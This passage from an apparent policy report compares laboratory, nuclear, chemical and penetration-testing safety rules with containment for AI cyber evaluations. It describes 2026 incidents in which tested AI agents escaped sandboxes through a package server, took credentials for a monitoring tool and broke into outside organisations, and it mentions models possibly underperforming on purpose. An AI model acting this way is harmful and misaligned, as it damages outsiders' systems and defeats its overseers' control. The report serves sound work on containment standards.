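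The 2014 incident in Atlanta happened despite adequate knowledge, money and binding rules, and similar incidents had happened before. In 2004, staff at a laboratory in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax that was supposed to be dead, and realised it was alive when 49 of the mice died. In 2015, investigators discovered that a US Army site at Dugway, Utah, had been sending out live anthrax as dead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later identified 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation in the US between 2003 and 2015, of which the Select Agent Program had recognised only ten. In 2017, regulators began to require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and keep records of each use.

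### The dispute over US oversight

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that no federal agency was responsible for high-containment laboratories as a whole, or knew how many there were. In 2017 it found that the Select Agent Program was not structurally independent, because the two departments that run it also own laboratories it regulates. Each department now inspects the other's laboratories, which is better than self-inspection but not fully independent. Outside the programme, institutions' own biosafety committees do much of the routine checking.

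Researchers complain about the cost of the rules. Dias and colleagues, in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared work on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law in 2002. The number of papers per million dollars of funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its former level, though scientists did not abandon the field. The law may not be the only cause, as the government spent heavily on biodefence in those years, including on buildings. Approval can also be slow. One laboratory that applied for registration in 2019 was approved in 2024, though the Select Agent Program's report doesn't explain the delay. Microbiologists also object to strict counts of vials, since a thief can take a trace of a bacterium from a vial and grow more.

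These critics are right that nobody has measured how much the extra work improves safety. The programme's supporters can answer that prevented accidents do not appear in the literature, and that the heaviest requirements apply to only 230 organisations. They can also cite the programme's own record, which shows no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003, and no illness among the general public.

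That claim appears to be true, but it is narrow. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague, and 92 other people needed preventive antibiotics, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. The researcher had been working with a weakened strain that the regulations exempted, so his death doesn't count against the programme. *Neisseria meningitidis*, which caused three of the eight deaths in Blacksell and colleagues' review, isn't on the select agent list either.

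Enforcement figures are just as open to interpretation. In 2024 the programme suspended no registrations, revoked none and referred one laboratory for possible penalties. Supporters take this as evidence that laboratories fix problems when inspectors find them, while critics think regulators punish too rarely. The system also depends on money from Congress. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reported that a 43-day funding lapse in autumn 2025 limited its work and delayed some inspection reports.

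### Which failures the rules reduced

The rules have probably reduced harm most in routine work by people who know they are handling something dangerous. Safety cabinets, protective clothing and medical checks all help prevent a spill from making someone ill, and an inspector can see whether a laboratory has them. Consistent with this, registered US laboratories have had few infections, and Dhawan and colleagues found better outcomes at higher containment. Even for this work, the evidence that the precautions help is clearer than the evidence that legally requiring them does, since many laboratories would use safety cabinets anyway.

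Rules worked much less well when staff wrongly believed that material was no longer dangerous. In Beijing, Oakland, Atlanta and Dugway, staff handled live organisms as if they were dead, and no barrier can stop material that staff carry out on purpose. Dhawan and colleagues found that failed inactivation contributed to both deaths and outbreaks. The American requirement of 2017 directly addresses this failure, but GAO's count ends in 2015, so it cannot show whether the requirement worked. Binding rules also failed at Pirbright, where Defra licensed the two organisations separately and responsibility for their shared drains remained unsettled.

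Mandatory reporting has had the clearest effect, at least on what regulators know. Canada's figures include infections and near misses that a search of public sources would not find. It is harder to show whether this knowledge prevents accidents, because a country that reports more will look more dangerous for a time even if its laboratories are becoming safer.

None of these records can reliably show how likely a very large accident is. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory escape, and the source of the 1977 influenza remains uncertain after almost fifty years. Because there are only one or two possible cases of that size, the annual risk could be several times higher or lower than the record suggests, regardless of how well the rules have prevented small accidents such as needlestick injuries.

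## What do nuclear, chemical and security-testing rules add?

Biosafety rules failed most clearly when staff trusted a safeguard that had not worked, as with the treatments meant to kill SARS virus in Beijing and anthrax in Atlanta. US rules for government nuclear sites guard against this mistake by grading each facility as if its safeguards did not exist. European rules on chemical plants require operators to show regulators that they have major accidents under control. Professional security testing is closer to a cyber evaluation because the testers break into computers. Its rules start with the consent of the computers' owner.

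### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites that contractors run. A federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 830, requires the contractors to assign these facilities to hazard categories, using the method in DOE's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). Category 1 facilities, in practice mostly large reactors, could cause serious harm beyond the site boundary. Category 2 facilities could cause serious harm elsewhere on the site, and category 3 facilities could cause only local harm. Less dangerous facilities are classed as "below category 3".

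For most facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material they hold. Category 3 starts at the quantity that, if released in an accident, would give a person 30 metres away a radiation dose of 10 rem. (A CT scan of the abdomen delivers roughly 1 rem.) Category 2 starts at the quantity that would give 1 rem to a person just under 300 metres away. The standard converts these doses into grams for hundreds of radioactive substances. For caesium-137, the thresholds are 0.711 grams for category 3 and 239 grams for category 2. For plutonium-239, they are 38.2 and 1,090 grams, but the higher figure applies only if an accidental nuclear chain reaction is impossible.

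Suppose a laboratory has half a gram of loose caesium-137 and 16 grams of plutonium-239. Neither quantity reaches its category 3 threshold, but the contractor must divide each quantity by its threshold and add the results. This gives 0.70 for the caesium and 0.42 for the plutonium, or 1.12 in total. A total of 1 or more puts the laboratory in category 3. The same sum with the category 2 thresholds comes to about 0.02, so the laboratory stays in category 3. Even excellent air filters, alarms and sprinklers would not change these totals.

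In a second, more detailed step, the contractor can consider physical facts about the material. The category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 assumes that half of it would escape. If the laboratory holds it in a solid form, 1% may be a fairer assumption, and the threshold then rises fifty-fold unless direct radiation from the material sets a lower limit. Two buildings can count separately if they share no ventilation or process pipes and a fire in one could not make the other fail. Material in sealed containers that have passed specified tests need not count at all, as long as the contractor keeps records to prove that they passed. However, the contractor has to analyse each possible accident as if nothing were in place to prevent it or limit the damage. Under the standard, the contractor also should not dismiss a physically possible accident just because its estimated chance is less than one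 in a million per year.

The category determines how much safety analysis the contractor must do. The Department of Energy's *Documented safety analysis* (2020) requires a facility in categories 1 to 3 to have a document that describes the work, identifies the hazards, examines both normal operation and accidents, and shows that the chosen controls are adequate. The department's *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy* allows a category 3 facility that is not a reactor to use a simplified version. The laboratory in the example could describe its hazards in words and rely mainly on limits on its stock and on general safety programmes. If it collected 240 grams of caesium-137, it would move to category 2 and have to use the full method. A facility below category 3 needs no such analysis, but quality assurance rules still apply.

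A new facility in categories 1 to 3 cannot start operating until the Department of Energy (DOE) has approved the analysis and its controls in a written report. The contractor must then work within the approved limits. A contractor that exceeds a safety limit must bring the facility to a safe and stable state and get DOE's permission before restarting. DOE can also impose civil penalties. EFCOG's *Regulatory Summary for 10 CFR 830 Subpart B Safety Basis*, guidance from a group of DOE contractors, advises contractors to report any violation of an approved limit or control, whether or not radiation escapes.

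Applying this method to a cyber evaluation would mean starting with what the agent could do to outsiders if there were no sandbox. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs would have received a high rating on that basis, however reliable the package server had seemed. But hacking ability is hard to measure. Nobody has an equivalent of 0.711 grams for it, and testers often run an evaluation because they don't know how capable the model is. The nuclear method would also need to change because it lets contractors leave out accidents that would take a long series of unlikely human errors with no motive behind them, whereas an agent stuck on a task has a reason to try one unlikely route after another.

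Another weakness of the regime is that DOE approves the safety of facilities it owns. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) describes how DOE officials rewrote the department's internal orders for a programme of experimental reactors, after President Trump called for at least three to be running by 4 July 2026. The officials cut about 750 pages, roughly two-thirds of the total, and shared the new orders with ten companies in the programme. The public did not know the orders existed until NPR obtained them. DOE says it kept its safety and security standards, but experts told NPR that the cuts could weaken both. Part 830 remained in force throughout, but much of the practical detail of nuclear safety is in orders like these, which a department can loosen without changing the regulation.

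### The safety case for chemical plants

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant spread dioxin over the Italian town of Seveso. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, is the latest version of the law that followed. Like the nuclear categories, it bases its requirements on the quantity of dangerous material. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a written policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes the site enters the upper tier, and the operator must also write a safety report. Britain applies the same system through its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations.

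The safety report is a form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity at a particular site is safe enough. The operator of a chlorine store, for example, would list the ways chlorine could escape, such as a corroded pipe or a lorry hitting a valve, and estimate how likely each one is and how far the gas would drift. It would then set out what would prevent or limit a leak and how staff would respond, with test results and maintenance records to show that these measures work. In Britain the operator must normally add a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

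A biosafety level gives the laboratory a ready-made list of precautions, whereas Seveso III requires the operator to choose its own and justify them in a safety report. The Seveso approach suits industries in which every plant is different and its operator understands it better than any official. It also makes the operator think about how precautions depend on one another, which a checklist may not do. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new technical knowledge calls for it. Such a review should catch outdated decisions like AISI's to allow open internet access, though five years would be far too long an interval for AI.

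The argument matters because the regulator can stop a site from operating. Under the European Union's directive, the authority must examine an upper-tier site's report and tell the operator its conclusions before the site is built or starts work. If the operator's measures are "seriously deficient", the authority must forbid the site to operate rather than let work continue while the operator makes improvements. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) repeat this duty for Britain and add a power to stop a site whose operator has not sent required documents. An operator that receives a notice to stop must obey it but can appeal to a tribunal. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that the Health and Safety Executive, or the nuclear regulator at nuclear sites, enforces the regulations together with an environmental agency.

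"Seriously deficient" is a high bar, and British law sets a lower one for offshore oil and gas platforms. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), a platform cannot operate once the authority has told its operator that the measures in the safety case are insufficient. The ban lasts until the authority changes its mind, even if the operator disputes the decision.

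COMAH also covers groups of sites where an accident at one could cause an accident at another. Operators in such a "domino" group must cooperate and share relevant information, including with neighbours that the regulations do not otherwise cover. A similar duty might have helped with the shared drains at Pirbright. It would also suit AI developers who share a contractor, as Irregular's customers did.

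Offshore safety cases came out of the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator be required to make a safety case, because compliance with detailed rules had not led anyone to examine the dangers of the platform as a whole.

### Can a safety case become a paper exercise?

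Critics object that whoever writes a safety case knows the conclusion before starting. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also noted that there was little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

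The best-known example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had received a safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the people involved missed the fire hazard because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved. The Ministry of Defence accepted the case anyway, and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, did not check it properly.

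Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and have them written by people who know the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Defenders of safety cases can add that the Ministry of Defence was judging its own aircraft, whereas the Health and Safety Executive doesn't own the chemical plants whose reports it reads. People can also complete a checklist without thinking, and binding rules did not prevent the CDC's anthrax accident.

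This reply has merit, but it makes the system depend on who reviews the safety case. Some AI developers have proposed safety cases for their own models. If OpenAI had written one in the spring of 2026, it might have said that the agents could reach only an internal server, which only supplied software packages. A reviewer who just checked that every claim had a supporting document would have approved it, but one with the skill and time to attack the server might have found the flaw before the agents did.

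### Professional security testing

Banks already hire penetration testers, who try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission and report what they find. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo an advanced form called threat-led penetration testing, usually at least every three years. The testers study the methods of criminals and hostile states that might target the firm, then use them against its live systems. The procedure builds on TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to match DORA.

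The firm first appoints a control team, a few staff who know about the test and keep it secret from the colleagues who defend the network. The control team proposes which business functions and systems the testers will attack, and the financial regulator has to approve that scope. If the scope includes systems that a cloud company runs for the firm, the firm must ensure that the cloud company takes part. Specialists then write attack scenarios, and the testers spend at least 12 weeks carrying them out. The testers keep the control team informed, and its leader can suspend the test if it threatens data or important services. At the end, the defenders learn about the test and review it with the testers. The firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator confirms in writing that the test met the requirements.

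The law also regulates the testers. They must have suitable skills and a good reputation, and either hold an accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. They need professional insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Some conduct is forbidden even with the bank's consent. For example, TIBER-EU has ruled out destroying equipment and threatening or bribing employees.

Consent protects testers only if it comes from the right owner. In 2019 the state courts of Iowa hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try to get into several courthouses. The sheriff of Dallas County arrested them inside one of the buildings, which belonged to the county. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but both men had spent a night in jail even though their client had authorised the test in writing.

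Under DORA, someone outside the testing organisation approves the scope, a named person can stop the test, and the testers carry insurance against their own mistakes. The cyber evaluations of 2026 lacked these safeguards. DORA's rules would also have barred AISI's agent from trying to deceive open-source maintainers, because a bank can consent to testers deceiving its own staff but not strangers.

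These rules rely on a human tester who is legally answerable. Most professionals take care to stay within the agreed scope, because if they stray they may commit a hacking offence, lose their accreditation and never work for another bank. An AI agent has no accreditation to lose, and hacking law is poorly suited to an attack that no person intended. Regular updates to a control team suit a 12-week campaign but may be too slow for agents, since OpenAI's agents organised a mass attack in three days.

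### Research on live malware

Researchers who study malicious software face the same problem with internet access that AISI did. Much malware contacts its operator for instructions and does little without them, so a researcher who cuts the connection may learn nothing. If the connection stays open, the researcher's machine may send spam, infect other people's computers or join an attack on a website.

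One answer is to start by blocking all traffic to the outside, as in GQ, a collection of infected machines that Kreibich and colleagues described in 2011. The researchers watch what a piece of malware tries to send, work out what each kind of traffic does, and let out only what they understand and need. They redirect the rest to decoys inside the system, such as a fake mail server that accepts spam and delivers none of it. The malware behaves fairly naturally, but each new sample takes skilled work. The method also assumes that approved traffic will keep doing the same thing, as OpenAI assumed about its package server.

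The DETER testbed, which the US government funded from the early 2000s, gave researchers a shared set of machines for experiments of this kind. A researcher could build a network there and release a worm into it, with the internet cut off by default. For experiments that needed some outside contact, Wroclawski and colleagues proposed in 2008 to divide containment between the researcher and the testbed. The researcher would limit the experiment itself, perhaps by altering the worm so that it could infect only machines with a particular marker. The testbed would add barriers designed on the assumption that this limit held. This division lets each side use simpler controls, but it fails if either side is wrong about the other, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular.

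In 2012 Rossow and colleagues published guidelines for malware experiments and compared 36 earlier papers with them. They advised researchers to redirect spam and infection attempts, block attacks that flood a website with traffic, and describe their containment when they publish, including how it might have affected the results. Of the papers, 71% did not describe any security precautions, though some of those researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Papers in the leading journals and conferences had similar faults.

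The guidelines were voluntary. The 71% figure describes the field's practice without them, so it can't be used to judge whether they changed anything. Their main sanction is that a reviewer may reject a paper, but that happens after the experiment and matters little to a company that never planned to publish. Malware is also easier to contain than an AI agent. It can be sophisticated, but most of it follows instructions a person wrote in advance, and a researcher who has watched a sample long enough can usually predict what it will do next.

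### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers it | Who approves | What they check | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE nuclear hazard categories | Enough radioactive material to cause a set dose, with no credit for safeguards; large reactors automatically | DOE, before a new facility operates | A safety analysis whose depth depends on the category, and the limits and controls in it | Report to DOE; shutdown and permission to restart after exceeding a safety limit; civil penalties |
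| Seveso III and COMAH | Dangerous substances above a set quantity, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine for a safety report | The authority gives its conclusions before construction or operation but issues no licence | The operator's argument and evidence that it controls major-accident risks | Compulsory ban on operation if measures are seriously deficient; prosecution in Britain |
| Threat-led penetration testing under DORA | A financial regulator selects the firm | The firm consents and the regulator approves the scope | Scope, testers' qualifications and insurance, risk controls, plan to fix weaknesses | Control team can suspend the test; regulator can penalise the firm; testers who exceed the scope risk prosecution |
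| Malware research guidelines | A researcher chooses to run live malware | Usually nobody outside the institution; the operator of a shared testbed such as DETER | Limits on outgoing traffic, and a description of containment in the published paper | Possible rejection of the paper; ordinary hacking and liability law |

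## Where does the laboratory comparison hold, and where does it fail?

AI developers have borrowed more openly from biosafety than from the other regimes described so far. In 2023 Anthropic named its safety levels after laboratory biosafety levels, and in 2026 journalists began to call escapes from tests "lab leaks". The comparison is useful for deciding who should check a test and when, but less useful for building the barriers that contain it.

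### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required stricter precautions than the last, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stricter precautions than those in place.

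Anthropic used "containment" for the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. Those included the model escaping during internal use, but the measures Anthropic listed were mostly against theft. At ASL-3, for example, criminals should be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and a hostile state should find stealing them expensive. A second set of measures governed how people used the model. The safety levels therefore dealt much more with theft and use than with which machines an agent could reach during a test. They also covered only catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so Claude's break-ins at three organisations in 2026 would have been far too small to count.

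Anthropic saw from the start that the comparison was weak at the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were for systems that nobody had built, while even the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist. It therefore defined only the lower ASLs and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic has since dropped much of this structure. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards, which is roughly the distinction between a risk group and a biosafety level. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level in advance, because dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into use that May. The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument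 that the risk is low, which is closer to a chemical plant's safety report than to a biosafety level. Anthropic still uses ASLs as names for precautions it already takes. Hacking is not among the four kinds of ability that the rewrite lists as calling for stronger measures.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable for voluntary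 promises, but a regulator copying Anthropic's levels would have a different problem, because even Anthropic, with the best access to its models, often could not tell whether they had crossed a threshold.

### "Lab leaks" in the press

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Gold (2026) wrote in *What went wrong* that there are strict rules for work on dangerous viruses but none for AI agents. In August, IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reported that unnamed security researchers had begun to use the term "AI lab leak". It argued that an agent needs only an open connection, rather than the host, border and time that a pathogen needs.

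Some virologists find the comparison unfair to virology. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retold the AI companies' disclosures as a satire about laboratories that leak one virus after another and still regulate themselves. She wrote that real virologists answer to their institutions and to local and federal law. She and Gold are right that virus laboratories face much stricter legal requirements than cyber evaluators do. But Rasmussen's claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks is harder to accept, because the US government decided in July that it had to stop funding some of their experiments.

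The phrase "lab leak" also suggests harm on the scale of a pandemic, but no cyber evaluation has come close to causing that. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likened the warnings about superintelligent AI to the fears about gain-of-function research and asked whether they were overblown. The case for containing tests doesn't depend on the answer, because an escape, like the one from Pirbright, can be costly without threatening humanity.

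### What carries over from the laboratory

Testers can roughly grade hacking ability. AISI's ranges distinguish a model that gets stuck at the first machine from one that takes over a whole network. Anthropic's trouble with thresholds is a fair objection to grading, but biologists' risk groups for pathogens aren't based on an exact unit either, and biologists disagree about borderline cases. Grades are still useful if most cases are clear and testers give doubtful ones the higher grade.

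The grade can also depend on the procedure. A model is less dangerous when it answers written questions about hacking than when it runs commands for 15 hours, much as SARS-CoV-2 is less dangerous in a swab test than in a growing culture. But the danger depends more on the tools, connections and safeguards in a run than on whether it is called a hacking test. The OpenAI agent that attacked a server in May, for example, was working on a spreadsheet.

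Layered barriers are useful in both fields if the layers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run in 10,000, and the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs is about 11%. But an agent that gets through the first barrier may find a password that opens the second. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for its monitoring tool. If an agent always finds such a password, the two barriers are no better than one, and at least one escape in the 1,200 runs is almost certain. Laboratories have shared weak points too, such as the drains at Pirbright, but getting past one filter doesn't help a microbe get past the next.

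The laboratory accidents that most resemble the AI ones involved mistaken trust in a safeguard. The Beijing laboratory had not properly checked that the SARS virus was dead, just as Anthropic had not checked that Claude's environment was offline. A simple test beforehand would probably have revealed either mistake. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, similarly concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary. He recommends that testers list every tool, credential and route out of the environment, and try those routes before a run.

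In both fields, much of the harm can fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and near misses give useful warning. NIH's draft would require a laboratory to report a failed filter. The equivalent in 2026 was the agents' first use of OpenAI's package server to reach the internet, seven weeks before the attack became public. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions by the intruding agents, most of which failed, so a regulator that asked for a report of every failed attempt would receive too many to learn much from them. Reports would have to be limited to barriers that failed.

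### Are safeguards like a weakened strain?

Refusal training and filters are the closest thing in AI to biological containment. A model that refuses to attack real companies might do little damage if its sandbox failed, just as a weakened bacterium should die outside the laboratory. Switching off these safeguards is like going back to the unweakened strain, and the laboratory rule would be to strengthen the other barriers. OpenAI's sandbox for ExploitGym fell short of that rule because it left a way out through the package server.

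The laboratory comparison supports stronger containment when a model's safeguards are off, but it doesn't support weaker containment when they are on. A weakened bacterium lacks something it needs to survive, while a model with safeguards keeps its full ability and the safeguards usually block its use. No AI safeguard has a measured escape rate like the one NIH requires for its stricter class of weakened organism, and AISI's red team got past one new model's safeguards within hours.

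A true equivalent of the weakened strain would be a model that could hack only the machines in its cyber range. Malware researchers can limit a worm to marked machines, but nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that developers can similarly restrict an agent that works out its own attacks.

### An agent can look for a way out

The laboratory comparison fails in one respect because an AI agent can search for a way out of its containment, while a pathogen cannot. An agent stuck on a task can study its sandbox, try one route after another and remember what worked. Pathogens do adapt, and bacteria can evolve resistance to a disinfectant, but they do so through chance mutations. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that models consider the consequences of their actions only if they have been trained to.

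A sandbox is harder to check than a laboratory filter. A laboratory can test a filter with harmless particles of a known size and be confident that it will also stop viruses of that size. Sandboxes have no equivalent standard test. The best test is an attack by skilled people or another model, and passing it shows only that the sandbox withstood that attacker. A sandbox that held GPT-5.6 Sol might not hold the models that solved Zero Energy after Sol had failed.

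Physical separation suffers less from this weakness, because an agent can't exploit a connection that doesn't exist. It is the closest equivalent in AI testing to the airlocks of a BSL-4 laboratory, and it is similarly inconvenient. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that developers might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly instead of running risky tests in the cloud. She also wanted staff to be able to cut a model's network access by hand.

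IBTimes UK is right to contrast the speed of agents with that of pathogens. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents went from one process to administrator rights within 13 hours. SARS usually takes days to cause symptoms after exposure, which gives officials time to trace contacts. A tester who reads the logs once a day may not notice such agents until they already have administrator rights.

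A pathogen's spread, however, is usually harder to stop. It multiplies by itself once it is outside, and closing the laboratory does not stop it. In July the agents' commands reached other organisations, but the testers could end the runs that produced them, as AISI did within an hour of its alert. They still had to deal with what the agents had left behind, such as stolen credentials, messages and malicious code. Ending the runs would not be enough if an agent copied a model's weights to an outside machine and ran the model there, though the testers' accounts of July describe nothing of the kind. IBTimes UK's headline claimed that such leaks could be harder to contain than COVID, which would be much more plausible for a copied model.

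A model's grade also goes out of date faster than an organism's. Laboratories retest BSL-3 facilities once a year, which is reasonable when the organism stays much the same. The length of hacking task that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. A grade could also fall. Anthropic's original policy allowed a model to move down a level if defences improved, much as a new vaccine can make an organism less of a threat.

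### What is easier in a digital test

A tester can record every command an agent sends and every reply it gets, which is how Anthropic could find its three breaches long after they happened. A laboratory can't reconstruct its airflow from months earlier to check whether a virus got out. But logs only help protect people if someone reads them, and testers should also keep them where the agent can't reach them.

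A digital test is also easier to stop and rebuild. AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its riskiest cyber evaluations: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had made them about two months after the incident. A laboratory that had to rebuild its ventilation would need much longer. This weakens the objection that strict containment costs too much to change once it is in place.

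AI testers can't catch anything from the agent they are testing, as laboratory staff can from a pathogen. This protects the testers but removes two safeguards for everyone else. The first is self-interest. A virologist has a personal reason to wear a respirator, while an AI tester who leaves a connection open puts other people's systems at risk. The second is early warning, because a sick worker is often the first sign of a leak. The Beijing outbreak came to light because a student fell ill, whereas the organisations that Claude broke into in April had no comparable warning sign to report.

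### Setting containment before the test

The hardest problem is that testers have to choose the containment before they know how much they need. Containment should match the danger of the test, which depends heavily on how well the model can hack. Testers find that out by running a cyber evaluation, with safeguards off and the model given every encouragement to succeed.

Biologists face a version of this problem. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson calls viruses made in the laboratory "of unknown potential", and he argues elsewhere that a virus's behaviour is hard to deduce from its genes. His example, in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, is a set of 285 virus genomes that researchers built from AI designs, only 16 of which worked. He campaigns against risky virology and has reason to stress the uncertainty, but the figure supports him here. Hospital laboratories face the problem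 every day, because they open samples before they know what is inside.

One solution is to classify a new model provisionally from its predecessors. NIH's draft does something similar for modified organisms, by assuming at first that each sequence will work as it did in its original source. This is quick and needs no dangerous test. It works if ability grows smoothly, but hacking ability may not. Siddik lists GPT-5.5 as solving 120 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet by July 2026 OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 at least once. (These figures are not like for like, because the second counts any success by any of the models.)

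Anthropic tried the obvious fix, which is to add a safety margin. Its first policy called for a margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin, and it dropped the sixfold figure.

Testers can also proceed in stages. They might start with short puzzles in a sealed sandbox, move on to a small cyber range, and allow longer runs or outside connections only if the earlier results justify them. Similarly, when American hospital laboratories suspect a dangerous microbe, they run a few simple tests to rule it out, and if they can't, they stop and send the sample to a specialist laboratory. Stages give testers evidence about the particular model they are testing. But easy puzzles may not reveal what a model can do during a longer run, and a model might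 do badly on purpose. The first stage also needs strong containment, because nobody yet knows what the model can do.

The third approach is to start with the stricter level of containment, as European law requires when a laboratory is unsure which of two classes its work belongs to. Anthropic did much the same when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The usual objection is cost, which was one reason the World Health Organization moved away from fixed levels. This objection is weaker here, since keeping a test offline costs far less than building a BSL-3 laboratory. The greater drawback is that an offline test is less realistic.

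These approaches work best together, with the high default first. A new model would begin in a sealed environment, and results from each stage could then justify looser containment in the next. Results from older models could raise the starting level but never lower it, because starting too low could harm outsiders. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have started in a sealed environment despite Sol's failures at Zero Energy, and only Astra's own results could have justified giving it more access.

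Even the highest containment level may not be enough for some tests. A standard for cyber evaluations would need to allow for postponing those tests, as the Asilomar participants did with their most dangerous experiments, at least until someone can show that the strongest sandbox can contain the model being tested.

### Which features transfer

Biosafety's ways of making decisions transfer better than its physical barriers and the tests of them.

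| Feature of biosafety | Does it transfer? | What cyber evaluations need |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Yes | A new assessment for each model |
| Levels that depend on the procedure | Yes | Grading by tools, connections and safeguards, whatever the task |
| Layered barriers | Partly | Layers that share no credentials or software |
| Weakened organisms | Mostly not | Stronger barriers when safeguards are off, and no relaxation when they are on |
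| Checking barriers before use | The principle does, the methods don't | Attacks on the sandbox by skilled people and models |
| Noticing a leak when staff fall ill | No | Automatic monitoring that can stop a run |
| Reporting near misses | Yes | A definition based on failed barriers, not attempts |
| Strict handling of unknown material | Yes | A sealed first stage, with access added as results justify it |

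## What would a containment standard require?

No law yet lists the containment measures a cyber evaluation needs, but government agencies and AI developers published a good deal of voluntary advice in autumn 2026. The agencies and developers agree on most of what a standard would contain, but not on whether an agent under test may have any connection to the internet. Containment and accurate measurement also conflict most on that question.

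### What the published guidance has in common

The most detailed official list has ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Three US agencies issued it on 16 October: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the list refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI.

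According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want testers to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. An agent should have only the access its task requires, on machines used for a single run. Any permitted traffic should pass through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses.

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. The directorate wants testers to secure the whole "testing harness", meaning the controls, tools, monitoring, working procedures and infrastructure around the agent. It says they should begin with threat modelling, working out how an agent could misuse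 each tool, permission and connection. If OpenAI's staff had done this for their package server, they would have had to consider what an agent could do with it besides fetching packages.

Six days later, OpenAI described its own changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it now runs models in sandboxes with restricted privileges, inside virtual machines, on a computer cluster cut off from the internet. It has also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so it also monitors the models.

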